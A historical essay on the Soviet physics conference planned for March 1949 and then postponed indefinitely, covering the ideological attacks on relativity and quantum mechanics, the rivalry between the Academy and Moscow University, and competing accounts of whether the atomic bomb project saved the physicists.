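# Soviet physicists, the atomic bomb and the cancelled physics conference of 1949: does being indispensable protect scientists?

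## Physics, Party ideology and the atomic project in the late 1940s

In the last week of March 1949, some 600 people were due to meet for a conference on the state of Soviet physics. The physicists among them expected an attack on colleagues whose critics thought them too fond of Western theories. But the Central Committee Secretariat, the Communist Party office that had approved the conference in January, postponed it without setting a new date, and it never took place. According to a well-known account, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the Soviet atomic project, persuaded Lavrenty Beria, its political chief, and through him Stalin, that a purge of physics would delay the bomb. If this bomb explanation is right, the physicists were safe because the state could not do without them, at least for a time, and their case bears on whether being indispensable protects scientists from the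 people they work for. To judge that, one needs to know what the physicists were accused of, who was accusing them, and how badly Stalin wanted a bomb.

### Materialism and the new physics

Dialectical materialism was the official philosophy of the Soviet state. Its materialist part holds that the world consists of matter, which exists whether or not anyone perceives it, and that human knowledge reflects this matter, crudely at first and then more accurately. Its dialectical part holds that everything changes through the conflict of opposed tendencies, with small changes accumulating until something new in kind appears. The standard example is water that warms degree by degree and then boils. Marxists applied both claims to nature as well as society. According to Holloway (2019), in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, this philosophy mattered to the Bolsheviks because they based their right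 to rule partly on a scientific understanding of history, and Engels and Lenin had worked hard to show that social and natural science shared one method and one philosophy.

Lenin wrote about physics in *Materialism and Empirio-criticism*, which he worked on in 1908 and 1909. After the failed revolution of 1905, some Russian Marxists had turned to the ideas of Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher who held that science describes regularities among sensations and should not assert a hidden world behind them. Lenin feared that this would split the movement. *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* (Pechenkin, 2025) quotes his definition of materialism as "the recognition of objects in themselves or outside the mind"; for an idealist, objects are combinations of sensations. After the discovery of radioactivity and the electron, some physicists had begun to doubt that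 their theories described an objective reality, a position Lenin called "physical" idealism. He did not dispute the discoveries. He wrote that modern physics was giving birth to dialectical materialism, and that the birth would also produce some dead waste for the rubbish heap.

Soviet students were still reading Lenin's book forty years later, and both sides in the quarrels over physics could quote it. Lenin had left the special problems of physics to physicists and claimed only their philosophical interpretation for philosophers. Defenders of the new theories made full use of this distinction. Abram Ioffe, who had built up the Leningrad school of physics, argued in 1934 that only an interpretation of a physical theory could be idealist, not the theory itself (Baranets, Verevkin and Gorshkova, *Physics, a "Party Science"?*, 2013). But nobody had fixed where physics stopped and interpretation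 began, so critics could always claim that a question of physics was a philosophical one.

Such a critic could find much to object to in both relativity and quantum mechanics. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, two observers in relative motion disagree about lengths, durations and whether two distant events happened at the same moment, and both are correct. To a hostile reader, this made space and time depend on the observer. In quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles developed in the 1920s, the equations give only the probabilities of different measured results, and the uncertainty relations limit how sharply a particle's position and momentum can both be defined. Niels Bohr added an interpretation, complementarity, in which the wave and particle pictures each hold only relative to a particular experimental arrangement. A reader of Lenin could easily take this as a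 denial that objects exist outside the mind. Aleksandr Maksimov, a philosopher at Moscow University, did so in a newspaper article of April 1948, in which he consigned Bohr's philosophy to Lenin's rubbish heap. Pechenkin points out that Maksimov did not want to reject quantum mechanics itself and that he objected more strongly to relativity.

The critics were partly right. In *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996), Kojevnikov finds that they lacked good physical arguments but were logically consistent in objecting, since the philosophy that had grown up around the new physics was not materialism of any sort, and it took serious work to present it as such. Those who did this work stressed the "dialectical" in "dialectical materialism", while their opponents stressed the "materialism". Kojevnikov also finds that both sides included physicists, philosophers and convinced Marxists, and that the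 physicists did more of the fighting, contrary to the later picture of ignorant philosophers hounding true physicists.

### What a fission bomb needs from either theory

People who tell the story of the cancelled conference often add that the bomb rested on the suspect theories. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, describes relativity and quantum theory as the basis of nuclear physics and of its instruments, such as particle accelerators. This is right for the field as a whole but needs some qualifying for a first fission bomb.

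An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, of uranium or plutonium, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If each fission leads to two others, 80 rounds produce about 2^80, or 10^24, fissions. That is roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of the metal, and the whole process takes about a millionth of a second.

Relativity explains where the energy of fission comes from. The fragments of a nucleus weigh about a tenth of one per cent less than the nucleus did. By Einstein's formula E = mc², in which E is energy, m is mass and c is the speed of light, the missing mass corresponds to about 200 million electronvolts per fission, compared with a few electronvolts from burning a molecule of fuel. But a designer can find the fission energy without the formula, by measuring the energy of the fragments or calculating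 how strongly their electric charges repel each other. Relativity also has little effect on the chain reaction, because the neutrons travel at around a twentieth of the speed of light, where the corrections are a fraction of one per cent. It matters more in large accelerators, where the particles approach the speed of light and fall out of step with the machine unless its builders have allowed for relativity.

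Quantum mechanics is needed to explain why heavy nuclei decay at random yet with a fixed half-life, why some of them split spontaneously, and why a slow neutron readily splits uranium-235 but hardly ever splits the much more common uranium-238. But the quantities used in a first design are mostly measured, above all the probability that a neutron of a given energy will split a nucleus it meets. Given those measurements, designers can calculate the amount of metal needed from equations for neutron diffusion and its compression from the physics of shock waves, and neither calculation is essentially quantum-mechanical.

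So a ban on Einstein's theory of relativity would probably not have stopped the first Soviet bomb from going off. A ban on quantum mechanics would have done more harm, but slowly, by weakening the training of new physicists. The physicists who made and understood those measurements had learned nuclear physics as a branch of quantum theory, and students who had not learned it that way would have been of little use to them.

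### The August session of 1948

Physicists had a recent example of what could happen to scientists who lost an argument. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and taught that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. He had dominated agricultural science since the late 1930s, but in the spring of 1948 he seemed to be losing influence. Agitprop, the Central Committee's propaganda department, had invited scholars to hold "creative disputes", and geneticists responded by attacking him. In April Yuri Zhdanov, the young head of Agitprop's science section, publicly joined them. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who sided with him. The Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, told Lysenko to organise a meeting, and Stalin edited Lysenko's report for it by hand.

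The meeting was the August session of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Lysenko prepared it in secret, Kojevnikov writes, and most of his critics were not there. At the final sitting he announced that the Central Committee had examined his report and approved it, and with that the debate was over. Later in the month the leaders of the Academy of Sciences, a separate and far grander body, met to confess that they had been too neutral. Its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, opened with self-criticism, and the secretary of its biology division lost his post. (Vavilov's brother Nikolai, a celebrated geneticist and Lysenko's main opponent, had starved to death in prison in 1943.)

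Kojevnikov explains why people in other fields wanted to copy Lysenko more by procedure than by doctrine. Scholars were borrowing the Party's set ways of handling its own quarrels. In a "dispute", members could disagree openly about a question that no authority had yet settled. In "criticism and self-criticism", subordinates attacked a local boss while a higher official refereed, and the boss was allowed to repent but not to defend himself. A congress ended the matter with a vote, after which the losing side had to dissolve and keep quiet. Lysenko had staged something close to a congress. Any faction with a grievance could see from his example that if it put its complaint in ideological terms and got the right meeting to pass the right resolution, its rivals would lose the right to answer.

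The result was not fixed beforehand, which gave people more reason to try. Kojevnikov counts five large discussions in these years that drew Stalin's attention and hundreds of smaller ones that drew little or none from the authorities. After August the tone grew harsher, and hunting for idealism became fashionable. The historian Anatoly Sonin, quoted by Pechenkin, writes that scientific institutions everywhere held meetings about the August session, where those present had to praise Lysenko and identify their own idealists and cosmopolitans.

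### The campaign against cosmopolitans

"Cosmopolitanism" was the charge of disloyalty to Soviet culture and deference to the West. By the late 1940s Stalin's government had moved a long way from the internationalism of Marxist doctrine. In early 1947 two medical researchers, Nina Kliueva and Grigory Roskin, got into trouble over an attempt to publish their book in America. The Party treated this as trading in state secrets and had the health ministry elect a "court of honour" to shame them. The Academy of Sciences set up a similar court in October, and Vavilov gave a speech on how unpatriotic it was to hand a possible enemy anything of scientific value. That autumn Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, declared that nobody could be a real Soviet citizen without shedding servility to the West. In 1948 a member of *Pravda*'s editorial board extended the argument to science, calling talk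 of an abstract "world science" harmful.

The campaign peaked after 28 January 1949, when *Pravda* ran an editorial against an "anti-patriotic group" of theatre critics. Most of the people then denounced as cosmopolitans in the press and at Party meetings were Jewish.

For a physicist the two accusations overlapped. Physical idealism came from the West, so anyone who repeated Bohr without a Marxist correction was open to both, and regularly publishing abroad or citing Germans ahead of Russians made things worse. Vavilov also took part. In a speech at the physics institute he directed, he named several of his staff who had failed to cite Russian colleagues. Pechenkin reads the speech as an attempt to get through the formalities without anyone being punished, and a philosopher at the time did complain that it was too soft.

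### The Academy against the university

The physicists who hoped to benefit from this were mostly at Moscow University. In the 1920s and 1930s the quarrel there had been largely about physics. Arkady Timiriazev, Nikolai Kasterin and their allies defended classical mechanics and rejected Einstein, while the group around Leonid Mandelstam, which included the theorist Igor Tamm, worked with relativity and quantum mechanics. According to Baranets and colleagues, the balance of resources shifted after the Academy of Sciences moved from Leningrad to Moscow in 1934 and Vavilov built up its new physics institute, FIAN, with many of Mandelstam's people. FIAN's funding grew, while the university's own institute got what was left over. In 1936 Boris Hessen, the dean who had backed Mandelstam at the university, was shot as a Trotskyist conspirator, and the modernists' position there weakened further.

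The war made the division worse. FIAN moved to Kazan and the university's physicists to Central Asia, and the Academy's institutes returned with a record of successful military research. Ichikawa's *Soviet Physicists during the War* (2013) traces much of the later ideological dispute to the jealousy that grew in these years among university teachers, some of whom later called themselves "patriotic and materialistic physicists".

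The conflict became open in 1944 over the chair of theoretical physics, whose holder also headed a teaching unit. Tamm had organised the unit and run it before the war, but the faculty passed him over and elected Anatoly Vlasov. Vlasov was an able physicist whose equation plasma physicists still use, though by then he was applying its method to many problems it did not fit. A group of academicians protested, and the authorities installed the theorist Vladimir Fock instead, but he lasted only two months. In July Fock wrote to the physicist Pyotr Kapitza that mediocrities made up more than two-thirds of the faculty's council, kept real scientists out, and used the slogan of an original Russian science to protect pseudoscience. Fock thought that Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of higher education, saw only two groups of roughly equal merit. Kapitza, Ioffe and two other academicians forwarded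 the letter to Molotov and demanded a new dean. They got one in 1946, along with a new holder of the chair, but both men were out within a year.

On Kojevnikov's reading, the main conflict by 1948 was institutional and no longer about concepts. None of the physicists still on the faculty was a full member of the Academy. They complained that academicians monopolised journals, privileges and money, and the academicians replied that the university was protecting bad science. The university physicists were the weaker side, and they could accuse the academicians of idealism and cosmopolitanism.

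### The atomic project

The state had also turned to the Academy's physicists for a bomb. Soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were working on a fission weapon, and the government began to take an interest in its own nuclear scientists. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, it chose Kurchatov, a 40-year-old Leningrad physicist, to lead the work. The government decided to go ahead in 1942, while the German army was still advancing. It first consulted several scientists without telling them what the spies had found, according to a review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

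The project stayed small until the Americans destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. That month Stalin put it under a Special Committee chaired by Beria, the longtime head of the secret police. A new directorate under the committee ran the mines, plants and building sites. Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor at his Moscow laboratory in December 1946, and Yuli Khariton led the design of the weapon at a closed settlement east of the capital. A reactor in the Urals began producing plutonium in 1948. A decree of March 1946 had sharply raised pay and spending for research in all fields.

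The project was "Problem No. 1" in official papers. Holloway reports that by 1951 it employed over 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in the Erzgebirge in Germany. Only a small fraction of them can have been physicists. The design of the first Soviet bomb owed a great deal to espionage and closely followed the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The physicists still had to make it work, with materials nobody in the country had handled before, for a political chief who did not trust them. They tested it on the Kazakh steppe on 29 August 1949, five months after the date set for the physics conference.

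## What was planned for March 1949 and how it was stopped

### The Markov dispute

The written record begins with an article about Bohr. Vavilov encouraged Moisei Markov, a FIAN physicist interested in Marxist philosophy, to write about his views on the philosophy of physics, in response to Agitprop's call for "creative disputes". Markov doubted that it was safe to publish them. Vavilov sounded out Agitprop officials, who seemed to approve, and "On the Nature of Physical Knowledge" appeared in February 1948 in a new journal, *Voprosy filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy).

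Markov attempted a materialist reading of complementarity. Most Soviet authors avoided the problem by leaving complementarity out as an idealist addition to quantum mechanics. A materialist can answer the charge that it makes objects depend on an observer by pointing out that the measuring apparatus is itself matter, so the dependence is between two material things and involves no mind. But this reply takes some care to work out, and a hostile reader could easily quote only half of it. Vavilov added a short introduction in which he hoped for a serious dispute that would not consist of "branding with infamous labels".

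On 10 April, Maksimov published the newspaper article "About a Philosophical Centaur", in which he dismissed Bohr's philosophy as rubbish, accused Markov of idealism and attacked the journal's editor, the philosopher Bonifaty Kedrov. In June Kedrov printed a set of letters about the article. Most of the writers sided with Markov and called Maksimov's criticism dogmatic. Markov was ahead by the standards of that spring, but after Lysenko's session in August, people stopped looking to letters in a philosophy journal to settle anything.

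### The letter to Malenkov

The university physicists disagreed about how to use the new situation. Nagao Hiroshi, in *The Emergence of the "Jewish Question" in Postwar Soviet Physics*, describes a meeting of the physics faculty's Party members, probably in late September 1948, where they argued over how to fight idealism. V. G. Zubov, who sat on the university's Party committee, complained that colleagues had denounced a mechanics textbook by Khaikin, one of Mandelstam's circle, as harmful and idealist without saying what was wrong with it. Nobody had written a replacement, and the students believed Khaikin rather than his critics. The audience applauded. Zubov also objected to members who drew a "geographical" line between materialism at the university and idealism at the Academy. When Vasily Nozdrev, one of the faculty's fiercest campaigners, compared the fight against idealism to the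 fight against Trotskyism, the secretary of the university's Party committee told him he had made a political error of principle.

The earliest known document about the conference itself is a draft letter of November 1948 to Georgy Malenkov, a Central Committee secretary who had returned to Stalin's favour that summer. In it, Kaftanov, by now minister of higher education, and Vavilov asked for permission to hold a conference on the lack of criticism of idealism, which they said was harming physics teaching and research. Pechenkin quotes their complaint that in many institutions "physics is taught in isolation from dialectical materialism", and that teachers made too little use of Lenin's book.

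The draft described a meeting of heads of physics departments from the ministry's own institutions, so it must have originated in the ministry. Vavilov edited it and added the words "with the participation of the Physico-Mathematical Division of the Academy of Sciences". Kojevnikov thinks he was trying to make sure that the Academy, which Lysenko had bypassed in August, still had a say. That seems right, since the insertion could have achieved little else. But it also means that Vavilov, the president of the Academy, helped to propose the conference. Kojevnikov points out that most accounts omit his signature and cast him as a protector of physics against the ideologists.

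The Secretariat gave the conference preliminary approval. On 17 December the ministry and the Academy set up an organising committee chaired by Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and deputy minister. According to Nagao, the conference was first planned for January. The Secretariat formally approved it on 31 January 1949 and set it for 21 to 26 March.

The approved plan was fairly harmless on paper. The event was called a *soveshchanie*, a meeting at which administrators listened to a superior and discussed how to do their jobs better. Its official topic was the state of physics in the USSR and how to improve the training of physicists. The planners had dropped a proposed talk by Maksimov on the struggle against idealism. Vavilov would give the only major speech on the first day, followed by a general discussion, and later sessions would cover specialised and practical matters.

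### Three months of rehearsal

The organising committee was supposed to prepare this programme, but in effect it held the conference in advance. Kojevnikov counts 41 long sessions over three months, and Nagao counts 42. Thirty-five were open, and 106 people took part in those. Speakers submitted their "spontaneous" contributions to the discussion beforehand, and the committee debated, amended and approved the texts. The university's representatives wanted a conference "on the level of the discussion at the August Session", and Pechenkin reports that Topchiev used much the same words.

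By the committee's own statistics, the university side attended at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as often. Nagao estimates that only about six of the physics faculty's 23 teaching units took an active part in the feud with the Academy. Vavilov was not on the committee and was busy organising three unrelated Academy meetings, but he knew what was coming. In his diary for 22 January, quoted in Vaganov's *On an Unknown Review of D. D. Ivanenko's Article by S. I. Vavilov* (2020), he described a wild commotion in Moscow over the "physical conference". He wrote that "all sorts of Kessenikhs, Ivanenkos, Putilovs" in the "Mokhovoe swamp", his name for the physics faculty on Mokhovaya Street, were getting ready to attack.

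Dmitry Ivanenko had spoken to the committee three days earlier. He was a first-rate theorist, one of the first to propose that atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons. He told the committee that some Soviet physicists were taking an interest in the dying idealism of the West, and that it was time to be explicit about the faults of Bohr's school in Copenhagen. He also criticized a new target, a "Cambridge" school of Paul Dirac, Arthur Eddington and Edward Milne. Dirac thought that mathematical elegance should guide physics, and Ivanenko said he could not tell whether this was a joke. Vavilov had already met this line of criticism in May 1947, when he reviewed an article by Ivanenko and called its philosophy "simply weak". He also noticed that Ivanenko scoffed at Eddington's juggling with numbers but had apparently taken his own figure for the number of particles in the known universe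 from Eddington.

Ivanenko's position was more awkward than his tone suggests. The police arrested him in 1935 and sent him to a labour camp. By his own account, Frenkel, Ioffe and Vavilov got him transferred to exile in Tomsk, where he could work. In 1949 his side was attacking all three, though Vavilov less openly. He had also lost his post at an agricultural academy after the August session. His biographer Gennadi Sardanashvili, quoted by Vaganov, writes that Ivanenko kept his university job largely because people in the Central Committee's science department supported him, and that he had to "work off" this support.

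The mood hardened after *Pravda* attacked the theatre critics on 28 January. By 2 February Nikolai Akulov, a specialist in magnetism at the university, was lecturing the committee on cosmopolitanism. The same month he wrote to Malenkov to denounce Ioffe, Kapitza and the late Leonid Mandelstam. He claimed that Kapitza had proposed an illegal "Politburo" for science that would include Ioffe, Vavilov and Kaftanov, the minister sponsoring the conference. Between 1943 and 1946 Akulov had repeatedly written letters accusing the chemist Nikolai Semenov of plagiarism and faking data, but the experts the Academy appointed to investigate found little to support him. Nor did he reliably follow the Party line, having defended the geneticists in 1948.

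Kedrov was Vavilov's main ally among the philosophers, and Ivanenko expected him to "open fire" on Anglo-Saxon bourgeois philosophy at the conference. Even so, Kedrov had to repent of his own cosmopolitan mistakes at a separate meeting in the Institute of Philosophy, and he lost control of his journal.

### Who accused whom

The committee's speakers limited their charges to individuals, mostly influential academicians, most of whom were Jewish. No speaker accused the Academy, any of its institutes or quantum mechanics itself of idealism, and nobody openly challenged Vavilov. Nobody in the committee mentioned the division between the university and the Academy, although everybody could see it.

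Kojevnikov adds that the criticism did not touch people who worked on the atomic bomb. This is true of Kurchatov and Khariton, but the committee condemned Lev Landau, whose group was doing calculations for the bomb, and some speakers brought charges against Tamm, who had begun work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948. Their accusers may not have known this, because the work was secret and, Nagao reports, only one of the university's full-time physicists, Yakov Terletsky, had any part in the project. The list of targets therefore does not show whether the accusers were avoiding the bomb project or were willing to attack it.

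The charges were personal, so each physicist had to be defended individually, and the outcome depended on the kind of charge. Akulov alleged that Mandelstam, who had died in 1944, had worked for Germany. Mandelstam's former student Aleksandr Andronov contested this and cleared him. Nobody could do the same for Yakov Frenkel, a Leningrad theorist who had argued openly against dialectical materialism in 1931. His critics read out what he had written 18 years earlier, and the committee quickly agreed that he was guilty.

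Others had to defend their citations, because the university's theorists felt that the Academy's had been failing to cite them. Vitaly Ginzburg, a young theorist at FIAN, prepared a speech for the conference in which he said he saw no need to cite Ivanenko and his colleague Arseny Sokolov everywhere, because he thought most of their papers had no value and had said so in print. This was an ordinary scientific opinion, but in February 1949 he was also using it to answer a political accusation.

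By the end of February the committee had largely agreed on each speaker's role. It instructed Frenkel and Markov to rewrite their speeches to criticise their own mistakes. The charges against Fock and Tamm lacked enough support, so they did not have to repent, but the committee advised them to criticise others more sharply.

Self-criticism of this sort took some skill. In 1947 the Party summoned the country's philosophers to criticise a history of Western philosophy by Georgy Aleksandrov, then head of Agitprop, and nearly 50 of them did so over more than a week. According to a later article by Kojevnikov, *Games of Stalinist Democracy and Ideological Discussions in Soviet Science* (1997), Aleksandrov could not defend himself, but endorsing the gravest charges would have ruined him. He thanked his critics and went through his errors again. Towards the end, he moved from repenting to telling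 the audience what they should learn from those errors. He lost rank but remained in charge of the people who had criticised him. Frenkel and Markov were in a weaker position because they had no high office to fall back on and the committee would read their confessions before they delivered them.

### Vavilov's speech

The longest argument was over the main speech. Vavilov gave Topchiev a first draft on 10 February. He had already changed the title from "On the State of Modern Physics and the Tasks of Soviet Physicists" to "Philosophical Problems of Modern Physics and the Tasks of Soviet Physicists". He took his examples of idealism mainly from popular books by Western authors. He reproached Soviet physicists, Landau and Frenkel in particular, for being uncritical and avoiding philosophical questions.

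He also objected to two technical terms. Physicists say that an excited atom emits light "spontaneously", which could suggest an event without a cause, and that an electron and a positron "annihilate" each other, which could suggest that matter vanishes, although the pair actually turns into radiation that carries off all its energy. A materialist could ask for better words without changing any equations, so this was about the mildest ideological criticism possible. Vavilov tried to be fair to Markov, calling him dogmatic for presenting quantum mechanics as a finished theory but defending him against the charge of idealism.

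The committee discussed the draft speech on 16 and 18 February. Topchiev secured a polite resolution that approved it "in general" and asked Vavilov to take account of the members' comments, which were blunter. Members found the speech "narrative rather than militant". They wanted "Ideological" instead of "Philosophical" in the title, stronger criticism of Soviet physicists, and explicit mention of the August session and of cosmopolitanism. They also wanted the defence of Markov removed.

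Handwritten insertions in Vavilov's surviving later drafts show that he made these changes, reluctantly in Kojevnikov's view. Even the president of the Academy could not keep his text neutral once a committee could judge it insufficiently militant. By the middle of March the committee had approved nearly all the other speeches, but Vavilov was still working on his.

### The draft resolution

Everything else was ready. The organisers had reserved a large hall, agreed how many of the 600 places each group should have, and printed the invitations. They collected the speeches in a volume for publication, drafted the resolution the conference was to pass, and sent all the material to the Central Committee.

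Nagao quotes the first point of the draft, by which the first task of Soviet scientists was the complete rooting-out of cosmopolitanism, the theoretical basis of every ideological distortion in Soviet physics. Then came the names:

| Physicist or philosopher | Charge in the draft resolution |
|---|---|
| Landau, Ioffe | obsequiousness before the West |
| Kapitza, Kedrov | cosmopolitanism |
| Frenkel, Markov | uncritical use and promotion of the idealist side of physical theories |

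The practical demands were for an All-Union Physical Society, new editorial boards for the journals, and more graduate students and research money for the universities.

Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have seriously changed the hierarchy of Soviet physics without banning any theory. The demands support his conclusion, since each addressed an old grievance of the university's. In 1946 a Moscow Party inquiry had already advised the ministry to review the journals' editorial boards. That same year the academicians got Aleksandr Predvoditelev removed as dean, and in 1953 he was still complaining that he had failed five times in 15 years to become a full member of the Academy. A new physical society would have given physicists like him a national body that the academicians did not control.

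It is also unclear what would have replaced a banned theory. Lysenko had his own biology to install, but the university physicists could not even produce a replacement for Khaikin's textbook. Ivanenko and Sokolov, who were among the most aggressive of them, made their living from quantum theory and had no wish to be rid of it.

Still, this judgement rests on a draft. Between December and March the plans had moved in only one direction, from a practical meeting about teaching towards a public trial of individuals, and they might have moved further in front of an audience of 600. Nagao takes a darker view of the organisers, arguing that they wanted to cast the Academy's physicists in the role of the geneticists and win the Party's endorsement for a "national" physics. A change in who ran physics could also have changed what students learned. Timiriazev, who had opposed Einstein since the 1920s,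 still held the university's chair of the history of physics, and his allies would have gained seats on the editorial boards. An outright ban on relativity or quantum mechanics looks unlikely. But anyone who wanted to teach or publish on Bohr's interpretation would probably have had a much harder time, and the six people named would have been dangerously exposed.

### What the files contain for March to October 1949

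The conference did not open on 21 March as planned. Neither Kojevnikov nor Nagao cites an official order to stop it. The earliest surviving decision to postpone it dates from 9 April, nearly three weeks later. Somebody must have stopped the preparations before then, or failed to give the final approval that the organisers were waiting for, but the known files do not show who.

The ministry kept trying, and on 2 April Kaftanov wrote to Malenkov proposing 10 May as the new date. Vavilov had signed all the earlier proposals but not this one, and Kojevnikov infers that he no longer supported the conference. This is plausible, but a missing signature is weak evidence for it.

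Kaftanov also sent Malenkov a long report on "serious shortcomings" in the training of physicists. Kojevnikov dates it to 5 April and Nagao to 19 March. They cite different pages of the same archive file, so there may have been two versions. Kaftanov proposed a thorough check of the leading teaching staff in physics, especially in fields that mattered for defence. He reported that the authorities held compromising material on 46 of the 518 heads of physics departments in higher education. He listed Akulov, who had denounced him to Malenkov in February, among those with a doubtful past. An attached table of physicists by nationality listed Jews as 12 per cent of the department heads and 25 per cent of the Academy's physics staff. So the minister was still pressing for a purge of some kind, but he meant to choose its targets himself.

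Malenkov's office passed the question of the date to Dmitry Shepilov, the head of Agitprop. In a short, undated note, Shepilov recommended that the Secretariat postpone the conference because the organisers had not prepared it properly. This reason is hard to take at face value after 41 or 42 sessions, a printed invitation and a finished volume of speeches, although the main speech does seem to have been unfinished. Kaftanov had asked for a delay of seven weeks, but Shepilov gave no new date, so the postponement he recommended was indefinite.

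The Secretariat took up the matter on 9 April. Its members were Malenkov, Mikhail Suslov, Panteleimon Ponomarenko and Georgy Popov, the Moscow Party chief whose 1946 inquiry into the physics faculty had found fault with both sides. The agenda was long, and they adopted Shepilov's version, apparently without much discussion. Vavilov was probably in the room, since the previous item was his proposal to make Topchiev a full member of the Academy.

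That same month the new editors of *Voprosy filosofii* published another set of replies to Markov, and this time declared his article wrong. But a journal could not bind anyone as a resolution of 600 delegates would have. Kaftanov's report sat unanswered at Agitprop until the autumn. On 6 October, five weeks after the bomb test, an official named Zherebtsov sent it to the archive with a covering note saying that the Secretariat had "cancelled" the conference. The Secretariat had only postponed it, and no decision to cancel it has turned up.

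## Why the conference was cancelled: the bomb explanation and its rivals

Physicists have long filled this gap in the files with the story that Kurchatov warned Beria. Kojevnikov finds that their folklore is unanimous on this, and popular accounts now present the story as fact. *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*, published by Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso, describes the conference as about to reject relativity and quantum mechanics for good when Kurchatov spoke up, but the draft resolution did not reject either theory.

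The bomb explanation needs four things to be true:

1. The conference would have held up the atomic project.
2. Physicists in the project told Beria so.
3. Beria or Stalin believed them, or at least thought the risk not worth running.
4. One of the two stopped the conference.

### Would the conference have hurt the project?

A week of speeches in Moscow would have disrupted the atomic project very little, but a resolution from 600 physicists would probably have set off a hunt for idealists in one institute after another, as Lysenko's session had. FIAN and the Institute for Physical Problems, where Tamm and Landau were doing their secret work, would have been obvious places to look.

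Landau's case still counts against Kojevnikov's remark that the critics left the project's people alone. *Towards a Study of the Phenomenon of Soviet Physics in the 1950s and 1960s* (Vizgin, Kessenikh and Tomilin, 2014) lists him among the 260 people who received the Order of Lenin in October 1949, after the bomb test, for their work on the project. Whether or not his critics knew about this work, it did not protect him from them. A year after the award, Agitprop officials were still complaining to Suslov that Landau chose his staff by nationality, on the grounds that the senior people in his department were all Jews.

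The conference could also have disrupted the supply of new physicists. On 17 December 1948, the day the organising committee was formed, the Council of Ministers ordered 16 institutions to train between 760 and 1,315 specialists a year for the directorate that ran the atomic industry. Moscow University alone had to train 110 to 145 physicists a year. A second decree, on 20 January, gave these students higher stipends. Kaftanov's ministry therefore had to expand the teaching of nuclear physics while preparing a conference that might throw its physics departments into disorder.

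But these dates also count against the bomb explanation. The Secretariat approved the conference eleven days after the second decree. In January the leadership wanted both many more nuclear physicists and a conference on the faults of Soviet physics, and apparently saw no conflict between the two. That spring Kaftanov argued that teaching staff in fields that mattered for defence were most in need of checking. Being important could bring scientists closer inspection as well as protection. If the bomb explanation is right, somebody changed the leadership's mind within about seven weeks.

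The conference could have harmed the bomb project enough to worry a manager, through lost time, frightened staff and perhaps the loss of Landau. Removing E = mc² from the textbooks would not have done such harm, because physicists could have built a first fission bomb without the formula. This distinction helps in reading later accounts of Kurchatov, which do not all attribute the same argument to him.

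### What people said Kurchatov said

Four versions of the story have a named teller. Two are in Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The first comes from General Vasily Makhnev, who headed the secretariat of Beria's Special Committee. In his version, Beria asked Kurchatov whether relativity and quantum mechanics really were idealist. Kurchatov answered that if they gave up the theories, they would have to give up the bomb too, and this worried Beria.

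The other version in Holloway's book goes back to Lev Artsimovich, a physicist at Kurchatov's laboratory. In this version, three leading physicists went to Beria in mid-March 1949 and asked him to call off the conference. Beria said he could not decide this alone and took the request to Stalin, who agreed.

Stalin's best-known remark on the subject belongs to this version. Lyons's 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, published under the same title, quotes Stalin as telling Beria, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." If the remark is genuine, only Beria could have reported it, and he must have repeated it to at least one physicist. It then reached Holloway by way of Artsimovich, who died in 1973, more than twenty years before the book appeared, so it probably passed through at least one more person between Artsimovich and Holloway.

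Beria also had a good reason to invent the story, since he could use it to let the physicists know that they owed him a favour and that the favour could lapse. The story sounds exactly like Stalin, but that may be because people tend to make stories more in character when they retell them.

The version from Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy, is easier to trace. Golovin told it to Eduard Kruglyakov, a physicist in Novosibirsk, who put it in a book in 2001, and Kowalski translated the passage for a physics mailing list. In this version, Beria suggests a purge of "idealistic physics". Kurchatov immediately replies that the bomb's design is based on relativity and quantum mechanics, Beria tells Stalin, and the session is cancelled. Golovin could have heard about the first conversation from Kurchatov, but he needed another source for what Beria and Stalin said to each other.

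The background Kruglyakov gives is also doubtful. He introduces the story by blaming the Central Committee's propaganda department for the destruction of genetics, but the head of the department's science section had sided with the geneticists, and the department's chief wrote the note that postponed the physics conference. Kruglyakov evidently assumed a general conflict between ideologists and scientists, and it is hard to tell how much of his story came from Golovin and how much from that assumption.

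The last version comes from Gersh Budker, another physicist from Kurchatov's institute, as retold in Yuri Orlov's memoir *Dangerous Thoughts* (1991). Kowalski's *Atom bomb saved physics?* reproduces the relevant pages. Budker told Orlov the story in the last years of his life, about 25 years after the event. Beria does not appear in this version. Kurchatov warns Stalin directly that even a slight distraction by a "philosophical discussion" would wreck the production schedule, and adds that the whole programme depends on the two theories. Stalin orders that nobody touch the physicists for now.

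Orlov dates this to "not long before Stalin's death", which was in March 1953, and describes the planned event as a special session of the Academy of Sciences. Neither detail fits 1949 well. The date fits 1952 better, when leading physicists wrote to Beria about an attack on quantum mechanics. Budker or Orlov may have combined the two episodes.

| Teller | Shortest likely route to print | Who raises the matter | Argument | Who decides |
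|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makhnev | Makhnev, an intermediary, Holloway | Beria | no theories, no bomb | unclear |
| Artsimovich | Beria, Artsimovich, an intermediary, Holloway | three physicists | the conference would harm physics and the project | Stalin |
| Golovin | Kurchatov, Golovin, Kruglyakov | Beria | the bomb's design rests on the theories | apparently Stalin |
| Budker | Kurchatov, Budker, Orlov | Kurchatov | a discussion would wreck the schedule | Stalin |

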